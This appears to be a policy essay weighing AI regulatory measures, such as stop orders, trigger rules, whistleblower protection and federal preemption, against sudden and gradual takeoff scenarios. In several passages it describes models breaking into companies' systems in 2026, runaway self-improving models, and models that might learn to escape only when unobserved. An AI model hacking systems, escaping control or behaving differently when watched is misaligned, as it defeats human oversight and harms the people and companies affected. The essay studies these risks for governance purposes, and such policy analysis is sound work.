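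Incident reports could miss a sudden takeoff, however, because it might not involve any incident. If each model helps to design a better one, nothing has escaped and nobody has been hacked, and the company would regard it as a success. There would be no victim like Hugging Face to announce it, and apart from the company's management, only employees or a verifier could tell the government. The June draft protected employees who report violations of federal AI law from retaliation, but the bill introduced in July left that protection out.

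Reports on internal use could fill part of the gap, but quarterly reports are too slow for a sudden takeoff. If it lasted six months, developers would file about two, the second just as it ended. LawAI would keep the quarterly schedule and add an update within 24 hours whenever a risk, including risk from automated AI research, substantially exceeds the level the developer last reported. This would work well for both gradual and sudden takeoffs, but developers would still judge their own risk. A measurable trigger might be better, such as a sharp fall in the time between model generations.

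A tougher rule could also backfire. A duty to report every escape, like the threat of a lawsuit, gives a developer a reason to train away the visible failures, and the training might only teach models to escape when nobody is watching. Officials would then receive fewer reports even though the models were no safer.

These problems make reporting less reliable as an alarm, but they don't justify listing it only as a measure for gradual takeoff. An alarm needs a short list of observable events, a deadline of hours or days, and a recipient who can act. Learning from near misses needs broader, more confidential reports, which can arrive weeks later. One law could provide for both. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could send a simple notice first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the event.

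Standards fit the usual sorting better, because developers could replace several generations of models while a committee debated how to test the first. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But a standard that exists before a sudden takeoff applies from the takeoff's first day. A list of hacking tests might be obsolete within two months. Rules on which records to keep, where to store them so that a model can't alter them, and what an incident report must contain would probably last longer, because they depend less on what the newest model can do. They would also help an official decide quickly whether to issue a stop order. The committee would have to finish these rules before the takeoff began, though, since even the ten months that Europe's code took is longer than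 a six-month takeoff.

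## Which measures are worth having at either speed?

Whistleblower protection, government testing and a core of expert staff look worth having at either speed. They place little burden on developers and make stop orders, licences and reporting laws work better. But none of them can stop a dangerous model, so a government with only these measures might watch a sudden takeoff in detail without being able to intervene.

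### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock call their programme "radical optionality". Governments would mostly hold back for now from telling companies how to build AI, and would spend heavily on the ability to do so later. The argument has four assumptions:

1. AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to get the benefits and limit the harm.
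3. A technology with serious military uses will need some government oversight in the end.
4. The capacity to oversee it takes years to build.

None of these refers to speed, so the programme might suit both kinds of takeoff. A libertarian would probably object to the third, and Winter and Bullock answer that nobody wants to leave private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, because a government that could build a good AI agency in three months could safely wait.

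The proposal is "radical" in how much it would spend. Winter and Bullock would pay for a measure even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, because a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history is worth almost any realistic sum. The only downside they worry about is harm to innovation. That may be sound advice for a treasury, but it does little to help a group with six staff choose which measures to ask for, because nearly every harmless measure would qualify.

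Much of the programme concerns information. Developers would publish what outsiders can usefully check, and send details that might help a thief or a competitor only to a federal agency. Audits would follow these disclosures. Agencies would set up secure channels for sharing warnings with each other and with allies, and Congress or regulators would assure companies that sharing safety information doesn't break antitrust law. These arrangements have to be in place before an emergency begins.

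Whistleblowers matter most when there is no incident to report. California protects employees who report violations of the law, but most of what a frontier developer does is legal, even when it is dangerous. SB 53 also protects disclosures about catastrophic risk, but only by staff whose job is to assess or manage that risk, so an engineer who notices a model designing its own successor might not qualify. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Republican senator Chuck Grassley, would protect people who tell an appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the company has broken no law. American railway workers already have this kind of protection.

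The programme would also establish CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, in law and give it more money and broader responsibilities. It would create a reserve corps of private-sector experts the government could call in during an emergency. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* recommends preparing similar teams outside government. It warns that agencies that adopt AI too slowly now may rush to install it in a crisis, when they have the least time to check it. A reserve corps seems unusually good value for a sudden takeoff, because a few people with security clearances and a standing contract could start work the next day.

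Winter and Bullock want rules that agencies can update, and would let federal law override state law only once a federal rule exists to replace it. The Senate voted 99–1 against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which suggests that the limit on overriding state law has support. They also want strong security for model weights, and would make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts.

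Their political argument, that much stricter measures had no realistic chance of passing soon, dates from April 2026. In September, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The argument probably still holds, because proposing a bill is much easier than passing one, but strict measures look less unthinkable than they did in April.

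### Awareness first

Marsh thinks the more basic problem is that officials don't understand what is coming. He says only a handful of people across the three branches of the US government understood this in 2025. He looks for measures that help in futures ranging from a deal with China to an unrestrained race between companies, and trusts only two kinds: those that build awareness and those that prepare for a deal, such as the chip registry.

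Marsh proposes a joint select committee of Congress to improve awareness. The best-informed members of both houses would spend two years investigating what the laboratories are doing and how the country should prepare for very fast progress. The committee could hold hearings, subpoena confidential information and hire its own specialists. The existing committees are large and overburdened. He also likes that Congress contains members with many different views and doesn't change course every four years, as the executive branch can.

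The idea reached the Senate leadership in November 2026, after Democrats won both houses. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the rivals for majority leader, suggesting a Senate select committee on AI and asking them to consider banning recursive self-improvement. Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee, mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a joint committee specifically because of automated AI research.

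A committee could easily go wrong. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that Schumer made a serious mistake in 2023 by doing much of the Senate's AI work in private. Marsh wants members who can discuss classified material, so some sessions would have to be closed, but the committee could still publish its findings and most of its evidence. Partisanship may be a bigger danger. Hickenlooper's letter presents the committee partly as a way to make Democrats the party that voters trust, which gives Republicans little reason to support it.

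The committee's usefulness also depends on when takeoff comes, because of its two-year limit. If Congress created it in January 2027, its members would be ready for a takeoff that began in 2028. Unless Congress renewed the committee, its staff would have left by 2030.

Marsh is much less sure about some popular measures, such as securing data centres against foreign spies. This would make theft harder, but it could also hide rapid progress from everyone else. It could encourage companies to push ahead too, since they have less reason to do so when they expect rivals to steal their models. Winter and Bullock count the same security as a clear gain. Both views could be right if Congress combined security with a duty to report internal progress, since the government could then still follow what laboratories were doing, though China no longer could.

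Marsh also has doubts about preparing to sabotage foreign data centres, export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and a government-run "Manhattan Project" for AI. Chip controls, for example, would slow China if takeoff came soon, but over a longer period they encourage smuggling, which makes chips harder to count, and push China to build its own chip industry. He thinks the benefit of adding experts to government outweighs the risk that a more competent executive could take control of the AI industry more easily.

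### Resilience first

Kapoor and colleagues would put most of the effort outside the laboratory. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when somebody has a dangerous model or a model misbehaves. *Resilience* is the ability to keep working through a disruption. A hospital that can run for a week without its AI system is resilient, and so is a power company that patches its software within a day.

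Kapoor and colleagues combine this with institutional reform. They ask how to make clinical trials faster, while many people only point out that trials will still take years even if AI discovers drugs faster. The same question could be asked about courts and regulators. Faster courts, for example, would make stop orders, licences and liability work better.

They call resilience the most neglected defence, which may no longer be true of funding. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". But committing money doesn't by itself put protections in place, such as backup systems in hospitals. In December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warned that AI was becoming part of the core functioning of American infrastructure faster than anyone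 could guard against the risks.

That dependence makes a stop order more expensive, so resilience is useful in a sudden takeoff too. In the earlier invented example, officials had to believe a $1 billion disaster was more than 30% likely to justify acting before a judge ruled. If good backups cut the cost of the stop from $50 million a day to $10 million, that threshold would fall to 6%, and officials could act on much weaker evidence.

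The AI Futures Project doubts that society's slow institutions offer much protection by themselves. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce models that make the supposed limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. If the AI Futures Project is right, backups would help with early accidents but do little against a vastly superhuman system.

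Yet writers from these two camps agree on many policies. They spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. They then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. They all support transparency about safety measures, independent audits during and after training, stronger whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

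People who expect very different futures agree on some measures, which is the best evidence that those measures don't depend on a forecast of speed. Their agreement doesn't show that the measures are strong enough, because people find it easy to agree on measures that don't force anybody to stop.

### One law for both speeds

A legislature adopts a *trigger rule* now, but the rule takes effect only if a stated condition is met. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany argues that such rules let lawmakers act without guessing which future will come, and let companies know in advance what would change. Several AI companies have already promised certain safeguards if their models reach certain abilities. Skladany considers these promises insufficient because they don't bind every developer, carry no penalties and leave companies to decide what is safe enough.

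Suppose Congress requires every frontier developer to give CAISI access, on the first of each month, to the best model it uses internally. CAISI then has five days to estimate the model's time horizon on secret tasks. If the horizon has at least doubled in two months, then starting seven days after the result, the developer may not use any new model for AI research until CAISI has tested it, which may take up to 30 days. The restriction expires after 120 days unless a fresh test meets the condition again.

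At the late-2026 pace, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grow by a factor of about 1.5 in two months, so the duty does not begin. If a six-month takeoff starts on 1 March and horizons begin to double every month, the horizon on 1 April is 2.4 times its 1 February level. CAISI reports this on 6 April, the duty begins on 13 April, and the model the developer finishes on 1 May is the first that has to wait. In a slow takeoff where horizons double once a year, they grow by 12% in two months, and developers never have to do more than lend the government a model once a month.

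A condition based on growth also avoids one weakness of time horizons. If the human completion times are all too high by the same factor, both tests overstate the time horizon by that factor, and the error cancels out.

The crude way for a developer to game the duty is to lend CAISI a weaker model, so the agency needs records of which models do the developer's research. A subtler way is to hold the rise in its models' horizon to 1.9 times every two months. The duty would then never begin, even though the horizon would grow almost sevenfold in six months, against about threefold at the late-2026 pace. Adding a second condition, a fivefold rise within six months, would catch this developer, but not until four months into the takeoff.

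The test could miss a takeoff if a model became much better at choosing research directions while its horizon on software tasks rose at the usual rate. The test could also run out of long tasks, because somebody has to find skilled people to spend 200 hours on a 200-hour task. The law could treat an unmeasurable horizon as meeting the condition, though this would cause false alarms in a slow takeoff. It could also let the Secretary of Commerce begin the duty based on other evidence, but that would bring back the official discretion that a trigger was supposed to reduce.

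**If officials ignore it.** The draft Colorado ballot measure *Initiative 2025-2026 #370* (2026) has precise numerical triggers. For example, when AI systems in the state pass a million daily interactions with residents, the notice to the state legislature becomes a public record. But the text says of the legislators' response, "What they do with it is their choice." A trigger that only sends a report is useful, but it doesn't slow or stop anything by itself. In the CAISI example, the duty should start automatically unless the Secretary publishes a finding that the test was wrong, and a court should be able to review that finding within days.

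Congress can also change a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. In 1985 it set falling targets for the budget deficit, with automatic spending cuts if it missed them. Two years later it moved the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993, and in 1990 it replaced the targets altogether. Congress might not have time to do this in a six-month takeoff, but a gradual one would give companies years to lobby for a higher threshold.

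### Is a safe choice strong enough?

A measure that helps a little at both speeds can be a worse choice than one that helps a lot at only one. Suppose, with invented figures, that better reporting cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points at either speed, while a stop order cuts it by ten points in a sudden takeoff and does nothing in a gradual one. The stop order is the better choice if the chance of a sudden takeoff is above 20%.

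But measures also change each other's value. If officials notice a runaway model in time in one case out of five, a stop order can work at most that often. If good testing and protected whistleblowers raise that to four out of five, the order could work four times as often. Without the order, officials would have no way to stop the dangers they noticed.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, says that most strategies will work in some futures and not in others, though one that works in all of them would be ideal. It adds that looking at one uncertainty at a time can hide how they combine. Marsh's doubtful measures depend as much on whether China and the United States can reach a deal as on speed, and a stop order also depends on who holds it.

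Winter and Bullock partly answer the charge that the government they propose would only watch. They want agencies to have flexible legal authority as well as information, and they suggest trigger rules. They also expect a better-informed government to need less drastic measures in an emergency. They think strict rules could become necessary and politically inevitable if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers had appeared.

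That last expectation is reassuring only if takeoff is slow enough for Congress to act on it. Their programme leaves out wider emergency powers, so in a sudden takeoff it would depend almost entirely on trigger rules, which they mention only briefly. If Congress passed everything in the programme except those rules, officials facing a runaway model would again have to improvise with export controls, although with much better evidence than they had in June.

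Marsh would reply that awareness creates political will, so informed members of Congress would pass stronger laws before they were needed. This is plausible, and the November letters suggest that it has begun, but it requires a warning period. Kapoor and colleagues would use a broad portfolio of defences, and they plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning if self-improvement arrives. Someone would still need the authority to act on that warning.

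The table below scores how well each measure would work in a six-month takeoff and a six-year takeoff, both starting in January 2029. The scores are based on judgement.

| Measure | Takeoff | Lead time | Speed of action | Works before visible harm? | Works if courts and agencies lag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop order | Sudden | Fair: bills exist, but none has passed | Good: binds within hours | Fair: depends on which bill passes | Fair: one official can act, if warned |
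| | Gradual | Good: Congress can pass it late | Good: still fast against an escape | Fair: slow harms never look imminent | Good: courts have time to correct misuse |
| Shutdown capacity | Sudden | Fair: months for a company, years for a country | Good: hours, once built | Good: needs no incident | Good: operators can cut the power |
| | Gradual | Good: builders can fit new data centres first | Good: ready if progress speeds up | Good: drills reveal faults safely | Good: needs only upkeep and practice |
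| Release licence | Sudden | Poor: Congress has not passed one since 2023 | Poor: misses models in internal use | Good: testing comes before release | Poor: testers must match monthly models |
| | Gradual | Fair: could arrive in the early years | Good: blocks a release at once | Good: tests improve with practice | Fair: definitions need regular updates |
| Liability | Sudden | Fair: negligence law exists, stricter rules don't | Poor: only fear of lawsuits acts in time | Poor: courts usually want a victim | Poor: no judgment before the end |
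| | Gradual | Good: existing law already applies | Fair: judgments take four years or more | Fair: small cases can deter larger harms | Fair: time for about one round of rulings |
| Technical standards | Sudden | Fair: a small group can write a code in ten months | Fair: old text applies, revisions come too late | Good: needs no accident | Poor: tests go out of date in weeks |
| | Gradual | Good: a late standard still helps | Fair: companies adopt it over years | Good: near misses can improve it | Fair: committees must keep revising |
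| Incident reporting | Sudden | Fair: state laws exist but have gaps | Fair: takes from 72 hours to 15 days | Poor: the research loop may cause no incident | Poor: somebody must act within days |
| | Gradual | Good: time to fix the gaps | Good: patterns can emerge over years | Fair: only if near misses count | Fair: a backlog delays the lessons |
| Government testers and experts | Sudden | Fair: reserve lists are quick, hiring isn't | Fair: can advise in days but stop nothing | Good: can find danger in tests | Fair: outside experts can fill gaps |
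| | Gradual | Good: early hires can train later ones | Good: can follow each new model | Good: learn which tests predict trouble | Good: make the agencies themselves faster |
| Whistleblower protection | Sudden | Fair: a bill exists but hasn't passed | Good: a warning takes minutes | Good: Grassley's bill covers legal dangers | Fair: somebody must answer the warning |
| | Gradual | Good: helps whenever it arrives | Good: can expose problems early | Good: needs no accident | Fair: retaliation cases can take years |
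| Joint select committee | Sudden | Good: the new Congress could create it in 2027 | Poor: hearings and laws take months | Good: can investigate without an accident | Fair: has its own staff but can't enforce rules |
| | Gradual | Good: can inform the first laws | Fair: findings may take years to become law | Good: can study slow harms | Fair: expires unless Congress renews it |
| Resilience | Sudden | Fair: backups take months, whole sectors take years | Good: backups start at once | Fair: can prepare early, but money often follows disaster | Good: operators can act themselves |
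| | Gradual | Good: each upgrade helps | Good: limits repeated accidents | Good: operators can learn from near misses | Good: works during long legal disputes |
| Trigger rule | Sudden | Poor: needs a new law and a trusted test | Fair: six weeks in the example | Good: measures ability, not damage | Fair: automatic, but needs monthly tests |
| | Gradual | Fair: time to pass it and improve the test | Good: stays inactive until progress speeds up | Good: needs no accident | Fair: the test needs constant updating |

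## Do the two kinds of ask compete, and what changes after a crisis?

The two kinds of ask compete, mainly for the attention of a few overworked people in Congress, although one bill can include both. After a crisis, legislators will consider measures they would have ignored a month earlier, and they tend to use text that somebody has already written. But a crisis doesn't guarantee a law, even when bills are available. In summer 2026 there was a serious incident and Congress had several bills to choose from, but by December it had passed none of them.

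### How one ask can cost another

Committee staff do most of the work of turning an idea into a workable law. Lenhart (2026) reports in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* that Congress has just over half as many of them as in the early 1990s. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Suppose a committee has two people who understand AI, and each needs three months to get a bill ready for a vote. The committee can then prepare eight AI bills a year, so a stop order and a standards bill have to compete for those places with bills on chatbots and data centres.

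Combining asks in one bill takes up fewer places on the legislative agenda but adds opponents. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, ran to 269 pages and also covered education, the workforce and research. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill built from the parts of the draft that concern the Commerce Department. It won much more praise, but it left out the draft's protection for whistleblowers.

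Politicians also trade one bill for another. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount an example in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In July the White House arranged for Meta and Google to send lower-level executives instead of their chief executives to a Senate hearing on child safety, and in return the administration backed a bill on sentences for sextortion. The parents of the boy for whom the bill is named objected that they had never meant it as a bargaining chip. Politicians can likewise grant an advocacy group's modest ask in exchange for dropping its more important one.

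Asks can also compete when a failed forecast made for one damages the advocate's credibility on another. Suppose a group wins a hearing for a stop order in 2027 by warning that a sudden takeoff will come within eighteen months. If nothing has happened by 2029, the same Senate office will be slower to return a call about standards. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found a similar effect in American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the rate of earlier false alarms was one standard deviation higher. Legislators probably also discount warnings after false alarms, though these numbers don't apply to them because they aren't householders deciding whether to take shelter. An advocate can argue for a stop order without a forecast by pointing out that models broke into real companies' systems in 2026.

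### Does a drastic ask help a moderate one?

Many campaigners believe that a drastic demand makes a moderate one look reasonable, which sociologists call a *radical flank effect*. The best experiments on this are in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), which ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, on the animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. A radical agenda alone didn't have this effect, so a group that asks for a ban on superintelligence without using such tactics may do nothing to help another group's audit bill.

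Ostarek and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, studied a real campaign by surveying 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The increase was small, the study had no control group, and the increase again followed disruption.

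On AI itself, there is decent evidence that talk of catastrophe doesn't crowd out other worries. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines to 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. All of these studies measured public opinion, though, and a committee with eight places faces a stricter limit than voters do on how many concerns it can consider.

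Reporting helps the case for emergency powers more directly. Lieu and Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face hack (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Without the disclosures, they would have had only a hypothetical rogue model to point to.

### The price of overriding the states

Many technology companies want *preemption*, the overriding of state laws by a federal law, more than any other concession. They first tried to get it while offering almost nothing in return. After the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium in July 2025, a coalition of companies tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. By December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits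 Wall in Congress* (2025). The 2026 drafts offered something in exchange.

| Proposal | What federal law would add | What the states would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No comparable safety duties | Enforcement of most laws regulating AI, for ten years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Public safety frameworks; outside verification within a year, then every six months; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years |
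| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frameworks; annual audits; a standing verifier for the largest developers; reports within 72 hours; emergency orders | Rules on frontier transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| FRONTIER Act revision, November 2026 | Also reports of near misses, and of incidents a developer should have known about | Depends on the final wording |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Emergency authority, among other powers | Little: states could set stricter rules |

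The June details come from the Future of Privacy Forum, which points out that "development" is hard to define. A law on how companies offer chatbots would probably survive, but one that makes them train or test a chatbot differently might not. Trahan's office preferred to say that the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish federalizing from preemption.

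Safety groups refused the June offer, and their refusal seems to have improved the July bill. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group had already run advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the text, and several critics changed their minds. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the July bill "meaningfully better" in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. That document collects praise for the bill, although several of the people quoted in it still list faults.

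The November terms are harder to judge. On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. A single word can change what a preemption clause covers, so a group should probably wait for that text before it endorses the trade.

Whether the trade is worth making depends partly on the speed of takeoff. The July terms look good for a sudden takeoff, because the states would give up reporting rules that probably didn't cover most of the summer's break-ins, and the country would gain a stop order. The loss is bigger in a gradual takeoff, because states improve on each other's laws. New York and Illinois tightened California's model in less than a year, and the FRONTIER Act has both New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's annual audit. Congress might have had a weaker model to copy if it had frozen state law after California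 acted.

The July bill also leaves a gap between the old rules and the new ones. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise liked the bill, asked that states keep their laws until the federal replacements are ready. Suppose the President signs the bill on 1 March 2027 and preemption starts that day. If Commerce takes its full 180 days to write the licensing rules for verifiers, it finishes on 28 August. A six-month takeoff that began with the signing would be nearly over before anyone could license the first verifier. Until then, the country would have little more than the emergency section.

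The November election changed who needs the bargain. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which upended Republican plans for preemption (Rijo, 2026, *Democrats win Congress*). But ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, and the President can veto whatever passes, so Democrats will still need something to offer Republicans. Some form of preemption is the obvious candidate.

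### How a window opens

A *policy window* is a short period when a legislature will pass measures it would not have passed before. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who drew on 247 interviews with people in American health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He describes three streams that run mostly independently. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years, whether or not anyone has asked for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, public mood and who chairs which committee. Major change becomes likely when somebody joins the three streams by attaching a finished proposal to a problem that politicians currently want to solve.

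Policy windows close quickly because attention moves on, key people leave, or legislators feel they have dealt with the matter. Passing a weak measure can give legislators that feeling as easily as passing a good one, and so end the chance for a stronger law.

Kingdon also described windows that open predictably, without a disaster, such as when an expiring programme comes up for renewal. AI advocates already use one of these, the annual defence bill. The House version passed in July by 216 votes to 212, and Lau and colleagues report that it includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents, with whistleblower protections.

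### Three crisis laws, checked

*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a 2026 essay by gabsherm, argues directly for drafting laws before an AI crisis. It claims that proposals written and relationships built before a crisis almost entirely determine what crisis legislation contains. The historical record supports the general idea, but the essay's three American examples are all less clear-cut than it suggests.

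The essay says the terms of the 2008 bank rescue law grew largely out of a three-page Treasury proposal written months before the crisis hit. This seems to merge two documents. In *The Financial Crisis: An Inside View* (2009), Phillip Swagel, then a Treasury official, describes a contingency plan from April 2008 that he and a colleague called "Break the Glass". The three-page bill went to Congress on 20 September, days after Lehman Brothers failed. The House voted down a later version on 29 September, and the President signed the final one on 3 October. The government had the idea ready, but Congress added the safeguards between the first version and the last. These were an inspector general, limits on executive pay, payment in instalments, and the removal of a clause that would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions.

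In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created, recommended a national law on reporting cyber incidents. The SolarWinds hack of government networks became public that December, but the reporting law passed only in March 2022, after a ransomware attack on a fuel pipeline, a failed attempt to put it in a defence bill, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The agency in charge then missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rules. About 25 of the commission's other recommendations were in the defence bill that Congress passed two days before the SolarWinds news broke. Advance drafting clearly helped, but a predictable chance to legislate helped more than the crisis did.

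**The PATRIOT Act** is the best example. President Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Clinton administration had asked for some of the law's surveillance powers the year before. Beryl Howell, who negotiated for Senate Democrats, describes hard bargaining in *Seven Weeks* (2004). Congress cut back a proposal for indefinite detention of foreigners and put expiry dates on several powers. The expiry dates gave weak protection, because Congress made most of those powers permanent in 2006.

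People inside government, or appointed by it, wrote all the early texts, as the essay acknowledges. The examples also include only laws that passed, and a fair test would count the drafts that didn't become law even after a crisis. For instance, after the Sandy Hook school shooting, a bipartisan bill on background checks for gun buyers failed in the Senate in 2013 with 54 votes in favor.

### Treaty texts and crisis roles

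Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues make the international version of this argument in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper for Chatham House, a British policy institute. They think binding agreement on frontier AI is close to impossible now, and that it may take a crisis to change that. So they want diplomats to draft treaties in advance that governments can adopt quickly. The drafts would fix the scope and main duties early, while separate modules would let negotiators adapt the text to the crisis. Existing bodies would enforce the treaties where possible.

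Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a family of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft was ready years before countries agreed. The draft is a good example of preparation, but no sudden disaster prompted the agreement, and a draft that can't be adopted until the politics change years later would be little help in a six-month takeoff.

The same paper also proposes giving government AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis and using trigger rules to give officials emergency powers, with courts watching for misuse. The United States isn't yet prepared to do this. The director of CAISI, its nearest equivalent to a safety institute, left in July after three months in the job.

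Wilkinson and colleagues are careful not to promise that crises produce good rules. They compare three:

- The financial crisis of 2008 hurt every major economy at once, and central banks already had the staff and powers to respond.
- The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. It led Britain to reorganise its cyber defences but produced little new international governance, because no institution had the job.
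- COVID-19 killed millions and still led to no strong system for the next borderless threat, as governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines.

By these standards, the break-ins of July 2026 look most like WannaCry. Computer security has respected experts and working channels, but the harm fell on a few companies, so Beijing and Washington had no shared loss. The likely result is some domestic change and no treaty.

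### What summer 2026 produced

The table lists the main responses, with what existed before Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July.

| Response | Date | Earlier preparation | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act: testing before release, voluntary incident reports | 21 July | Probably some, since OpenAI admitted its role the same day | Not law |
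| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Unclear | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Public draft since 4 June | Not law; under revision |
| Bill to clarify how antitrust law applies when companies share information about AI risks | July | Unclear | Not law |
| California's laws on independent evaluators and AI auditors | Signed 9 September | Both bills dated from early 2025 | Law |
| White House accord with AI companies | 29 September | Built on earlier voluntary schemes | In force, but voluntary |
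| Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI | October | President Trump promised an "AI Force" in September | Assessment due within 120 days |

The best-prepared federal bill built on earlier work. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the June draft reused text from several bipartisan bills, including an older one to establish CAISI in law. One supporter of the July version said it "wasn't a panic bill scribbled over a weekend". The bill also gave legislators somewhere to add new ideas. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that in August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models and hold a committee vote in September. But as of 9 September, the U.S. House of Representatives had recorded no action since referring the bill to two committees the day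 it was introduced.

In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were ready, but the politics were not. An election was two months away, and the President was calling AI safety warnings a "hoax". Companies also moved faster than Congress. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic promised to slow development, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September. The White House accord followed four days later. Voluntary promises may have let some legislators feel that somebody had dealt with the problem. They might also have been all that anyone could get before the election.

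The window hasn't fully closed. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about the incidents. The new majorities have also promised their own investigations. Another window, predictable well in advance, is the opening of the new Congress in January.

### One window, or none

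Waiting for crises works much better if there are several. Suppose, for illustration, that each serious incident has a 20% chance of producing a good law. A six-year takeoff with one incident a year would give a 74% chance of at least one such law. A six-month takeoff with a single incident would give 20%, and the research loop might cause no incident. Congress can act in time when it wants to, since the bank rescue took 13 days and the PATRIOT Act took 45. But a law can't produce trained inspectors or refitted data centres within 15 days of passing.

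A frightened legislature may also pass a bad law. Companies have drafts ready too, and according to the essay, more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists work on AI. A crisis bill could combine a weak duty with permanent preemption, or create a stop order with no expiry date or court oversight. People who want safeguards on an emergency power therefore have as much need as its supporters to draft clauses in advance.

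Worst of all, politicians might respond to an AI disaster by speeding up AI development. If they blame China or criminals, the natural remedy is to build a better American model sooner. Even the July break-in was used to support opposite conclusions. Hugging Face had contained the attack with a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and Nvidia and its partners cited this as proof that defenders need more open AI tools. Their point about defence is reasonable, but a bill based on it would be very different from the one Lieu and Moran wrote.

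## How should an advocacy group divide its effort?

An advocacy group should usually work on measures for both sudden and gradual takeoff, but not equally. It should start with emergency powers and shutdown capacity, which are nearly useless if they arrive after a sudden takeoff has begun. Liability and standards can come later because they would still help partway through a gradual takeoff. The right split depends on how likely a sudden takeoff is and how much a few people can change a bill's chance of passing.

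### What groups ask for now

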